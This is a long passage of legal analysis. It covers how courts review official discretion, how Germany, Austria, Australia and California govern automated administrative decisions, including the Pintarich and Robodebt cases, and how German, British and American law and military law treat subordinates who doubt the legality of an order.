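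The government cited no such statute. It relied on the President's inherent power to use troops to protect federal staff and buildings. But it had long maintained that the Posse Comitatus Act allowed such protection because protecting people is not "executing the laws". The Court answered that if protection did not count as executing the laws under that Act, it could hardly count under the Guard statute.

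Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justice Clarence Thomas, replied that legal obstacles can also make people unable to do things, as when a driver with a suspended license is unable to drive to work. Alito would have accepted the President's finding, either under *Martin* or on the government's evidence. He described rioters ramming vehicles and slashing tires, and said more than 30 officers were injured. Kavanaugh agreed with the majority about "regular forces" but would have gone no further. Trump had not yet found that the military was inadequate, and Kavanaugh thought the President would have "great discretion" in deciding whether it was.

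The majority expressly left open whether courts can review a president's findings under this or any other statute. The case was also at a preliminary stage, so the majority ruled only on what was likely. Still, the case shows that a court can decide what a president must find without deciding whether his finding was correct.

About a week later, the government gave up its attempt to keep control of the California Guard, and Trump announced that troops would leave Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland, according to Davis Vanguard's *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard* (2026). The government later tried to drop its appeal in the California case too. The three judges who had let the deployment continue in June 2025 refused to allow this, by two votes to one, and on 23 October 2026 the same majority ruled the deployment unlawful.

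Judges Jennifer Sung and Eric Miller followed the Supreme Court on "regular forces". They also rejected the claim of a rebellion as outside the "range of honest judgment", Fox 11 Los Angeles reported in *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. The conservative site RedState explains in *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) that they found sporadic violence but no organized uprising. They held that the order violated the Constitution as well as the statute, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to call out state militias. Judge Mark Bennett dissented because he thought the court should have let the government drop the appeal.

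After the ruling, the President could still invoke the Insurrection Act, a stronger power to use troops at home, or send active-duty soldiers under a claim of constitutional authority. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the Supreme Court's reasoning makes both harder.

### Taking officials at their word

In all these cases, judges had to decide how far to believe the government. They normally start with the presumption of regularity, which Thomas invoked in the census case. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes it as an assumption that an agency is truthful about how it reached a decision, what information it relied on and why it acted. Someone who disputes the agency's account needs clear evidence.

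Under the presumption of regularity, a judge accepts that the FDA's priorities really were its reason for not suing. This is different from deference, which means accepting the priorities themselves. Without the presumption, the government would have to prove routine facts in thousands of cases, which would usually waste everyone's time.

Since 2025 many judges have stopped relying on the presumption of regularity. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) tracks cases in which courts found fault with the second Trump administration. By 20 November 2025 it listed 26 cases that raised concerns that the government had disobeyed court orders, more than 60 in which judges distrusted what the government had told them, and 68 findings of arbitrary and capricious conduct, up from 52 two months earlier. By March 2026 the number of distrust cases had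 reached 90, according to Just Security.

ProPublica, an investigative news organization, reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticized government lawyers and found more than 40 that explicitly mentioned the presumption. In one immigration case, the government produced a record of a drug conviction from 2009, when the detainee would have been four years old. Judge Christine O'Hearn of New Jersey said she would no longer accept the government's factual statements unless someone with personal knowledge swore to them. Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, wrote in a case about a hospital's medical records that the Justice Department had proven "unworthy of this trust".

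The Justice Department told ProPublica that its lawyers serve "with integrity, in accordance with their ethical obligations and the law." It said one of the critics, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui, was wrong on the law and prone to editorializing, and noted that the chief judge of his district had overruled him.

These counts show that distrust is widespread among judges appointed by presidents of both parties, but not how often the government misleads courts. Nobody has counted the cases in which its statements held up, or made a comparable list for earlier administrations. The findings of arbitrary conduct are also a poor measure of honesty, because an agency can truthfully give a bad reason. And judges can be wrong to distrust a witness. In the Illinois case, Alito complained that the district judge had doubted two officials because they described arrests without mentioning that grand juries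 had refused to indict three of the people involved. She had not checked whether the refusals came before the officials gave their statements.

The same dispute arose over the President's own reasons in *Trump v. Cook*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four on 29 June 2026. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over an allegation that she had lied on mortgage documents before joining the central bank. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". The government argued that no court could review the President's view of what counted as cause. In oral argument, its lawyer cited *Martin v. Mott* and the presumption of regularity.

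Chief Justice John Roberts agreed that, short of impeachment, only the President could decide to remove a Federal Reserve governor, but he did not agree that the President could do so "for any reason, or no reason". A court had to interpret "cause", and because of the Federal Reserve's independence, the cause had to be substantial. Roberts repeated his remark from the census case that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free", and warned that a president could otherwise use any past misstep as a pretext. Cook kept her job for the time being because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer the charge.

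Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads this as permission to examine a president's motives. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor, reads it much the same way and deplores it. Both may overstate its reach. The Court decided the case on the lack of notice and a hearing, and Roberts's remark came in a passage about a statute that limits the President's reasons. The remark may matter little under a statute that leaves the reasons to him, like the one in *Dalton*.

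### Why judges hold back

Courts give several reasons for declining to examine officials' choices, and they often don't separate them. The reasons have different limits, so it helps to consider each one on its own.

One reason courts leave these choices to officials is expertise. The FDA knows better than a judge which violations endanger the most people. But expertise is a weak reason to accept an official's reading of a statutory phrase such as "regular forces", because interpreting statutes is a judge's job.

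Another reason is information, since a judge sees mostly what the parties file. Story worried about military secrets, and Alito argued that only a president and his staff could survey all of the nation's military needs. The problem is smaller when the facts are public, as they largely are in a street protest, or when a judge can read secret documents in private. Judges' limits in expertise and information may not apply to someone inside the office, including an AI system that can read its files.

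Judges also point to democratic accountability. Voters can punish a president who closes a shipyard or sends soldiers into a city. They are a much weaker check on the dismissal of a CIA employee, because they will probably never hear about it.

The argument from the separation of powers would apply even to a judge who knew everything. The Constitution makes the executive responsible for enforcing the law, so a court that decided whom to arrest would be doing another branch's job. Justice Kavanaugh relied on this argument in *United States v. Texas*. It is weaker when an official claims a power that belongs to Congress, because declining to review his action then doesn't keep the branches separate.

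The last reason is that courts sometimes have no workable standard for judging a choice. The CIA Director, for example, may dismiss any employee when he deems it advisable, and a judge reviewing the dismissal would have little to go on except her own opinion of it.

### What a refusal to review leaves open

None of these reasons is a finding that the official acted lawfully. In *Fair Measure* (1978), the constitutional scholar Lawrence Sager developed this point by describing what he called underenforced norms, rules that courts enforce less fully than their meaning would require. Equal protection was a leading example. Judges uphold most tax laws if they can think of any rational basis for them, because they are badly placed to sort fair taxes from unfair ones. A tax they uphold may still treat people unequally. Sager argued that the full rule still binds legislators and officials, who must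 apply it themselves where courts stop short.

He was writing about the Constitution, but the argument also applies to statutes when a court holds back because of its own limits. The majority in the Texas case came close to making this argument when it declined to say whether the government was obeying the arrest statutes. In the Los Angeles case, an official would also have been wrong to read the June 2025 ruling as settling that the deployment was legal, because the judges found only that it was probably lawful under a very deferential standard.

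One objection is that a duty no court will enforce is a legal duty in name only. The future Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described law in 1897 as a prediction of what courts will do. Daryl Levinson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that judges shape constitutional rights with the remedies in mind, so there may be no complete right apart from what courts enforce. If so, an official who looks for the "full" rule may find only her own political views. And if every official enforces her own version of the law, the government becomes less predictable and perhaps less lawful.

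Holmes's account is useful to someone deciding whether to sue, but it gives no guidance to an official who sincerely asks what the law requires of her. Levinson's point is harder to answer, and it is a good reason for officials to be modest about vague norms such as equality, but it has much less force against a definite statute. If a judge dismisses a lawsuit over a statutory duty to arrest certain people, the statute still requires the arrests.

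A stronger objection is that a court sometimes refuses to act because there is no further rule to break. When Congress gave the Indian Health Service a lump sum, it left the division of the money to the Service. Anyone who called the choice unlawful because no court had approved it would be inventing a limit. So it matters why the court declined. If the statute left the choice entirely open, the official was free to make it, subject to the Constitution. If the court lacked a proper plaintiff, could not judge the evidence or had no power to review the president under the Administrative Procedure Act, it did not settle whether the decision was legal. The Director who dismisses an analyst to hire his nephew has broken the law, even though the analyst may be unable to challenge the dismissal in court.

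## Which official acts the law lets machines perform

When a court declines to review a choice, it leaves that choice to the people who made it. If a machine made the choice, perhaps no person weighed it. Some legal systems therefore limit in advance which decisions a machine may make, and Germany's limit is close to the line between ministerial and discretionary acts.

### Germany's ban on automating discretion

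Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic equipment if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). An administrative act is a binding decision on a particular case, such as a permit or a fee notice. The section took effect on 1 January 2017 (Ludwigs and Velling), and most German states have since copied it (Guckelberger 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*).

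An official has discretion if she may choose what to do once the law's conditions are met. She has a margin of assessment if the law lets her judge whether a condition is met and courts largely accept her conclusion, as they do with examiners' marks.

Even a decision that involves no discretion needs legal authority before a machine can make it. In 2024 Germany's aviation office could not automate certificates for drone pilots because the aviation rules did not provide for it, according to a proposal published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets broadcasters automate notices for the fee that funds public radio and television, but repeats the ban on automating discretionary decisions.

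Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, trace the reasoning to a parliamentary report. Section 35a confirms that a decision can be valid even if no person took part in it. It also serves as a warning against automating unsuitable cases, and it leaves the choice of suitable ones to the legislature rather than to the agency that would save money. On one reading, lawmakers wanted to confine machines to cases that computers handle easily and courts can review in full. Another reason comes from the law on abuse of discretion, under which a German authority errs simply by never considering whether to use its discretion.

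Critics point out that the test doesn't match what is hard to automate. A statute may make a permit depend on whether there is a "prevailing public interest" against it. Section 35a does not exclude that question, because a court can review it in full and treat it as having one right answer. Yet Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer regard it as beyond an algorithm. They rely on an article from 2018, when agencies mostly used programs that followed fixed rules. The mismatch is more troubling now that a language model can write a fluent answer to such a question, because an agency might be tempted to use one.

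The ban may also be too broad. If the facts leave only one lawful option, no one loses anything if a machine picks it. The same might be true if an agency has already bound itself by internal rules on how to use its discretion, though Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case.

German tax law instead allows automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Software screens tax returns for anomalies and sends the suspicious ones to staff, who also check some at random. Taxpayers can ask for an official to handle their return by filling in a special field on it. This test seems more sensible for mass decisions because it depends on the case as well as the wording of the statute. Its weakness is that the screening criteria are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which cases the tax office treats as ordinary.

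Section 35a has had little practical effect so far. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention only a few uses, mainly the broadcasting fee and vehicle registration. Bavaria's own 2022 law omits the ban on automating discretionary decisions and instead requires regular checks of the algorithms and a way to reach a human adviser.

### Austria's alternative

Austria is about to go further by letting authorities issue written decisions without a person's approval, using either fixed rules or AI. Its lower house voted for the change on 23 September 2026, and *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the upper house's consent was regarded as a formality. The government's explanatory notes say that discretion does not in itself rule out automation, for example if the administration has settled by decree how officials will use that discretion.

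The law relies on other protections. An authority must test the system and document the tests, keep checking its output, and be able to stop a case and give it to a person. Except for certain penalties, anyone who receives an automated decision can object within two weeks without giving reasons. The decision then lapses and a person must make a new one.

Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalization, told a parliamentary committee that the law was for mass decisions such as similar grant applications, and expressly not for individual building permits, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). But the law lets ministries, and sometimes the authorities themselves, choose by regulation which subjects it covers. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that Süleyman Zorba, a Green member, objected to this in debate.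 Another member, Veit Dengler, complained that the law treats generative AI like any other automation.

The right to object is generous, but people get human judgment only if they ask for it. A business with a lawyer will probably notice that its grant is too low, but someone who struggles with official letters may miss the two-week deadline, even though their case may have most needed a second look.

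### When a computer's output counts as a decision

Many Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as an official's. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, for example, the head of the department may arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the department head's own.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a provision. Mr. Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum in tax and interest. He received a letter saying the Office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest, and he paid it. An official had entered some details into a system that generated the letter from a template, and had not read the letter before it went out. The Office later said it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

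A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed with the Office. They held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never concluded that Pintarich could keep the interest, so the letter did not express a decision. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation.

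Kerr's position is more attractive for the person who receives the letter. Pintarich could not know what an official had been thinking, and an agency that can disown its letters has less reason to check them. The majority's test also makes automated outputs harder to challenge, because Australian courts mostly review "decisions". In the majority's favor, if whatever a template prints binds the government, a typing error could give away public money that no official had chosen to give.

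The law can deal with this problem by attributing a machine's decision to a person, who is then answerable for it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, says that a system needs express legal authority before it can make a decision under a statute. It adds that the statute should identify a responsible person by title and treat the system's output as that person's decision.

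The note separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that need judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" for a licence. It doesn't ban automating decisions that need judgment, but agencies must seek legal advice first, and Senate committees will examine the proposal.

Barlow reports in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* that a bill on Australia's disability insurance scheme would let computers go well beyond calculations by exercising discretion, making evaluative judgments and even forming a "state of mind". The last phrase appears to be a response to *Pintarich*. Parliament can tell courts to treat an output as if someone had thought about it, but that would not ensure that anyone had.

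### Robodebt

Australia's best-known failure of automation involved a duty that left officials no discretion. Social security law set how much benefit a person should receive in each two-week period, based largely on her earnings in that period. The government could recover any overpayment.

Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the government took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging recorded her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The system treated her benefits as overpaid unless she could show otherwise, which might mean finding old payslips.

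The scheme did correct arithmetic on incorrect facts. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was invalid. The scheme had wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), and a Royal Commission found it unlawful in July 2023.

Germany's ban on automating discretionary decisions would not have prevented this error, because calculating the benefit involved no discretion. Another German provision might have helped, because it requires an authority that automates a decision to consider relevant facts that the person reports and the automatic procedure would miss.

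The Royal Commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, but Australia still does not have one. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025) and promised a framework again in July 2026 (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. *No more Robodebt*, in The Medical Republic, reports that the bill would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, but that the government is unlikely to support it while it works on its own version.

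### Always adopting the machine's answer

An agency can keep a person in charge of every decision and still let a machine make the choice. Common-law countries such as Britain and Australia call one form of this error fettering, which means unlawfully giving up discretion by applying a fixed rule or a machine's output without considering the individual case.

The rule against fettering allows officials to adopt policies. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a British department had discretion to give grants for industrial equipment and had decided not to pay for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought many gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the department's refusal to pay for them, because a department handling many applications may adopt a policy, even one precise enough to be called a rule, as long as it will listen to anyone with something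 new to say.

A computer could apply the £25 threshold. But to avoid fettering discretion, somebody would have to read the company's argument that thousands of cheap cylinders are different from one cheap tool, and have the power to act on it. Austria's arrangement partly meets this standard, since a decree fixes the usual answer and an objection brings in a person, but it would fail if that person simply applied the decree again.

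Suppose an official receives a recommendation on each licence application and accepts all 1,000 in a year. That record is suspicious but doesn't prove that she fettered her discretion, because the recommendations may have been good. It would help to know whether she had time to read the files, whether she knew she could disagree, and what happened when an applicant raised something the system had not considered. If the law required her to grant a licence whenever fixed conditions were met, her record would matter much less, because she would do her job by accepting every correct recommendation.

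German law places few barriers on software that only gives advice, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer warn that officials may stop using their discretion and accept its recommendations uncritically. On a similar problem in private lending, the European Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it significantly determines whether a bank refuses a loan. A person's sign-off on the loan decision doesn't change that, and the American "principal basis" test is supposed to work in much the same way. One commentator objects that how much a person relied on the score is harder to prove than whether a person took part. The objection is fair, but a test that only requires a person to take part is easy to meet by having someone approve the result without reviewing it.

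### Building permits in California

California has gone furthest in making discretionary decisions ministerial to speed up home building. State regulations under the California Environmental Quality Act describe a ministerial decision as one that involves little or no personal judgment about the wisdom of a project or how to carry it out. The official applies fixed standards or objective measurements to the facts. A building permit is ministerial if the official only has to check that the zoning allows the structure, that it will be strong enough, and that the applicant has paid the fee.

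Ministerial permits are exempt from the Act's environmental review, which can take a long time and gives opponents grounds to sue. The legislature has used this exemption to encourage housing. SB 35, a 2017 law, requires ministerial approval for certain apartment projects in cities that have fallen behind their housing targets. The projects must meet objective standards, which need no subjective judgment and which the builder and the city can both check against a benchmark known in advance. A height limit of 35 feet qualifies, but a requirement that a building be "compatible with the character of the neighborhood" does not.

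A local government can't make a permit ministerial just by calling it that. Stanislaus County treated all its water well permits as ministerial. In *Protecting Our Water v. County of Stanislaus* (2020), the California Supreme Court rejected this blanket classification because one of the permit standards required an official to judge whether a well was far enough from sources of contamination.

Objective standards also suit software. After fires destroyed thousands of homes around Los Angeles in January 2025, the county and the city adopted a tool from the Australian company Archistar that compares building plans with local codes. The tool uses computer vision, machine learning and coded rules, and the governments received it free, according to The Real Deal's *Caruso nonprofit secures AI tools to hasten LA rebuilding* (2025). LA County (2025) opened its pilot in July 2025 to owners of fire-damaged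 single-family homes in two communities.

An owner uploads a PDF of the drawings and gets a report on each requirement. For a house that replaces the old one "like for like", the tool checks whether the new height and footprint stay within 110% of the old. It can also check room sizes, ceiling heights, windows and smoke alarms. LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a January presentation, lists what the tool cannot yet check, including structural calculations, energy documents, and plumbing and electrical plans. County staff still review the application. According to Archistar's slides in the same presentation, some cities allow approval with no human review.

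There is little evidence on whether permits arrive sooner. Archistar advertises a cut in permit times from 12 months to under two, or instant approval where no person has to check. LA County's own slides from March, in *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026), claim "time savings" without giving a number. Archistar's *AI Plan Review Platform* quotes one customer who measured a 54% reduction in plan processing time and another who saw savings of roughly 50% on zoning.

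The vendor chose these testimonials, and the second figure covers only projects whose applicants used the tool. People who check their plans before filing may be better organized or have simpler houses, so their permits might have come faster anyway. A fair test would compare similar projects with and without the tool and count how often staff found errors the tool had missed.

### Should machines get the duties and people the choices?

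These laws suggest automating duties and leaving choices to people, a simple rule with much in its favor. A machine that follows fixed criteria treats an official's friends and enemies alike, and a program that adds up election returns would not have refused to certify Otero County's primary on a gut feeling. When people make the choices, someone can hear an unusual argument and answer for the result.

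The rule goes wrong when a duty depends on facts that are hard to establish. Robodebt is the worst example, but there is a much smaller one in Los Angeles. Whether a new house is more than 10% taller than the old one has a single correct answer, but the old house has burned down, so someone has to work out its height from surviving records. If the records conflict, a person needs to weigh them, because otherwise the machine will apply an exact rule to a guessed height.

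The distinction between ministerial and discretionary acts is therefore a better guide to what a machine should not do than to what it can do. An agency needs a good reason and clear authority to automate a choice that the law gives to an official. Even when the law imposes a fixed duty, the agency has to ask where the facts will come from and who can correct them.

### Where the discretion goes

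A choice may only move elsewhere when someone turns it into a fixed standard, though the simple rule also assumes that it disappears. Two Dutch scholars, Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, explained why in 2002. They described three stages of government work, using student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands as examples. In a "street-level" bureaucracy, officials meet people and judge their cases. In a "screen-level" one, they enter details into a computer that structures the decision. In a "system-level" one, the computer handles nearly every case, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer the public's questions.

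In a system-level bureaucracy, the designer often has the discretion. Suppose a zoning code limits height to 35 feet but doesn't say where to measure from on a sloping lot. A planner at the counter would decide this for one house, and the owner could argue with her. A programmer who automates the check decides it for every house in the county, perhaps without realizing that she is interpreting the law.

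*AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* offers evidence that the shift is not inevitable. In Valencia, Spain, software flags possible irregularities in public contracts, and civil servants decide what to do about them. Research on earlier technology also found effects in both directions, depending on the task. But keeping people in the process does not guarantee that others can see how they use their judgment. A Dutch subsidy system recorded what social workers decided but not how much discretion they had used.

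Australia's care system for older people is a more worrying recent case. An Integrated Assessment Tool, introduced in November 2025, classifies what people need. By July 2026 the government had received 834 requests for internal review of its decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That number is weak evidence of the error rate without the total number of assessments. The Senate nevertheless passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' professional judgment, not replace it, which suggests that senators thought the tool left assessors too little discretion. The lower house had not yet passed the bill.

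Moving discretion to designers replaces the habits of 500 officials with one set of rules, which is easier to inspect. Corrections then reach everyone at once, but so do mistakes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* adds that officials with different moral outlooks correct one another and sometimes question instructions, and that AI may reduce this variety. A legislature that converts choices into code should at least require the agency to publish the rules, so that people can dispute the legal interpretations in them.

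### Interpretations written by AI

An agency might go further and have AI interpret the law. American courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation merely because a statute is ambiguous, but under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) they may still find it persuasive. They consider how thoroughly the agency studied the question, how well it reasoned, and whether it has been consistent.

In *AI Deference*, Frazier argues that an interpretation should get no persuasive weight if AI generated or substantively informed it. He calls this the Reality Doctrine. He argues that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for an interpretation, and that it lacks the informed judgment that makes an agency's view valuable. It can also produce inconsistent interpretations, which undermines the rule of law. He worries that agencies could use AI to search for statutes they could reinterpret to advance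 their agenda.

His argument is strongest against the part of *Skidmore* that rewards experience. If officials have run a pension program for 20 years, a judge has reason to listen when they say how a clause works in practice. The judge does not have the same reason to listen to an official who signed, without checking, a new reading that a model drafted in a minute.

But a judge can test a machine's argument from a statute's text and history just as she would test a person's. If the argument is sound, ignoring it because a machine suggested it would make her more likely to misread the law. Frazier's rule would also be hard to apply, since "substantively informed" could cover an official who used AI to find an old case and then spent a month on the question herself. The rule would also give agencies a reason to hide such use.

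A narrower rule would keep most of what is valuable in his proposal. The agency would disclose significant use of AI and name an official who had checked the sources and could defend the interpretation. A court would give credit for experience only if the agency showed that people with experience had formed the interpretation. Courts already consider consistency under *Skidmore*, so they would give less weight to an agency's interpretations if it generated a new one whenever its priorities changed.

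## What human subordinates may do with a doubtful order

Agencies that automate some decisions still employ people to carry out the rest, and those people sometimes think an order is unlawful. An official whose staff always obeyed could use her office for anything they were able to do, but she could not run it if they followed only the orders they personally considered lawful. Civil services and armies have developed several procedures for handling such doubts.

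### Germany: object, then obey

A German federal civil servant must follow her superiors' instructions, but she is also personally responsible for the legality of what she does. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act deals with the conflict in steps:

1. She raises her doubts with her immediate superior without delay.
2. If he upholds the order and she still has doubts, she takes them to the next superior up.
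3. If that superior confirms the order, she must carry it out. She no longer answers for its legality, and she can ask for the confirmation in writing.

If there is no time to reach the second superior, the immediate superior can confirm the order alone. But the subordinate may not carry out even a confirmed order if doing so would violate human dignity, or if she can recognize that it would be a crime or a lesser offence punishable by a fine.

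Suppose a superior tells a customs officer to charge an importer a duty that the officer thinks the statute does not authorize. She objects twice, her superiors overrule her both times, and she collects the money. Her superiors then answer for the decision, and the importer can ask a court for a refund. The procedure makes most sense for mistakes like this one, which somebody can correct later. It also helps superiors who didn't know the law. The officer must object, so if she keeps quiet to avoid trouble, she remains responsible.

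The procedure is weak because nobody outside the hierarchy has to be told about the objection. If both superiors want the unlawful result, they can confirm the order and it goes ahead. The importer may never learn that the officer who took his money thought the charge was illegal, and so may never sue.

### Britain: ask for it in writing

In Britain, outsiders do hear about it, at least where money is involved. The top civil servant in each department, the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer, who answers to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* requires accounting officers to test significant proposals against four standards:

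- **Regularity:** the spending has a legal basis and the approval of Parliament and the Treasury.
- **Propriety:** it meets high standards of public conduct and respects Parliament's expectations.
- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing, for the public purse as a whole.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out properly and on time with the resources it has.

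An accounting officer who thinks a proposal fails one of these tests first looks for a change that would fix it. If there is none and the minister still wants to go ahead, she must name the standard at issue and ask him for a written direction. Once she has it, she must follow it "without further ado".

She also sends the papers to the Treasury, two committees of MPs, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending. She normally publishes them too. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, the accounting officer then carries out the decision and the minister is responsible for it.

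An accounting officer can challenge far more than unlawful orders. Whether a policy is worth its cost is usually a discretionary choice, and the minister is entitled to make a bad one. The accounting officer cannot stop him, but she can require him to sign a written direction to proceed.

In April 2022 Home Secretary Priti Patel issued a direction for her plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which she hoped would deter people from crossing the Channel in small boats. *Ministerial Directions*, a list of examples on a website about the civil service, quotes her permanent secretary's objection. He did not believe anyone could find enough evidence of a deterrent effect to show that the policy was value for money. The plan went ahead. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled it unlawful because Rwanda was not safe for the asylum seekers, a question the direction had not addressed. A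 new government cancelled the scheme in 2024.

Ministerial directions used to be rare. The Institute for Government counted 55 between 1990 and 2015, or about two a year. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives seven for 2018, five for 2019 and 19 for 2020. Most of the 2020 directions concerned pandemic support for businesses, when officials had little time to show that a loan scheme would be good value, so the increase is poor evidence of abuse. The government's collection, *Ministerial Directions*, lists some for every year from 2018 to 2026.

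These counts may be too low, because ministers can keep a direction confidential. The accounting officer must still send the papers to the MPs and the auditor, but the public doesn't find out. In HM Treasury's *Ministerial Powers* (2026), a minister who was asked whether there had been any confidential directions since July 2024 said the government does not publish that information.

Ministers may accept the embarrassment, as Patel did. The guidance is also unclear about the worst cases. The accounting officer must follow a direction, but a direction "does not permit unlawful action", so it does not help her if she thinks the spending is plainly illegal. Under the Civil Service Code, an official who has exhausted the complaints procedure and still cannot carry out an instruction has to resign.

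The written record of an official's objection sometimes matters more than anyone expected. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary responsible for overseas aid, objected that a British-funded dam on the Pergau river in Malaysia was bad value. Foreign Secretary Douglas Hurd directed him to pay. After the objection became public, a campaign group sued. The statute allowed spending to promote development, but the government's own advisers had judged the project economically unsound. In 1994 the High Court held that the aid was unlawful because ministers had used the power for a purpose the statute did not cover. Lankester's objection helped the court reach that finding, although he had objected to the cost. Civil Service World traces the routine publication of ministerial directions to this affair.

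### The American right to refuse

American federal employees traditionally had to "comply, then grieve", which meant carrying out an order and challenging it afterwards. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 made an exception. Under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b)(9)(D), a manager may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would require her to violate a law.

Managers had lobbied against a broad right to disobey. The president of the Senior Executives Association told Congress in 1987 that employees should obey first and challenge the order later, unless lives were at risk. The final wording was a compromise between what Congress called citizens' right to "a law-abiding government" and managers' wish to prevent insubordination.

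Timothy Rainey discovered how narrow the exception was. He oversaw a contract for a State Department training program in Africa, and in 2013 his supervisor told him to make the contractor rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. Rainey refused because he thought this would violate the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rules for buying goods and services. His supervisor took away his contract duties.

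In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews most federal employment disputes, ruled against Rainey. The clause he relied on protected people who refused to break "a law". A nearby clause mentioned any "law, rule, or regulation", so the judges concluded that Congress had meant only statutes when it left out rules and regulations. They admitted that his policy arguments had some force and suggested that Congress could change the text.

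Zuckerman Law's *Congress Strengthens Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*, a page from a law firm, explains that Congress overturned *Rainey* in 2017 by adding the missing words. The amendment probably did not lead to many more refusals. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) noted that employees had not used the protection often, and Congress's budget office expected few new cases.

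Before she refuses, the American employee does not have to tell anyone except the person who gave the order. If her manager punishes her, she can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisals, and then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. If she wins, the manager broke the law. In the meantime, she bears most of the risk. Another clause protects an employee who reports something she "reasonably believes" is illegal, but the refusal clause lacks those words, so she may lose if she has misread the rule.

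Under whistleblower law, disclosing "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" counts as whistleblowing only if the employee reasonably believes the disclosure reveals a violation of law or some other serious wrong, such as a gross waste of funds. An employee named Standley lost a case that reached the Federal Circuit (2017) partly because an administrative judge found that he had complained about "a policy decision". The judge also found that he had no evidence of being punished for refusing to break the statute he cited.

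The clause's biggest gap is in whom it protects. It does not cover employees of the FBI, the CIA or several other intelligence agencies. It also excludes jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", and the people in those jobs are probably the most likely to receive a legally doubtful order from a political superior.

In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule that could put many more career employees in that category, known as Schedule Policy/Career. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) puts the number at about 50,000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the President would move the positions himself by executive order, and unions had already sued.

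OPM maintains that these employees will be safe from retaliation because each agency must adopt rules against it. But OPM (2026) confirms that the agencies will enforce those rules themselves, in place of the Office of Special Counsel. An employee punished for refusing an illegal order would therefore have to complain to the agency that punished her.

### Orders a soldier must not obey

Armies give subordinates less room to object because hesitation can get people killed. Under the US *Manual for Courts-Martial*, courts presume that a military order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys it does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover an order that is illegal on its face, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order cannot use it as a defence if he knew it was unlawful, or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known.

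The best-known American case is that of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley claimed that his captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him of murdering at least 22 people, and a military appeals court upheld the conviction in 1973 because anyone of ordinary sense would have known that such an order was illegal. After border police shot villagers returning home at Kafr Qasim in 1956, an Israeli military court had expressed the same idea by writing that a "black flag" flies over a manifestly unlawful order.

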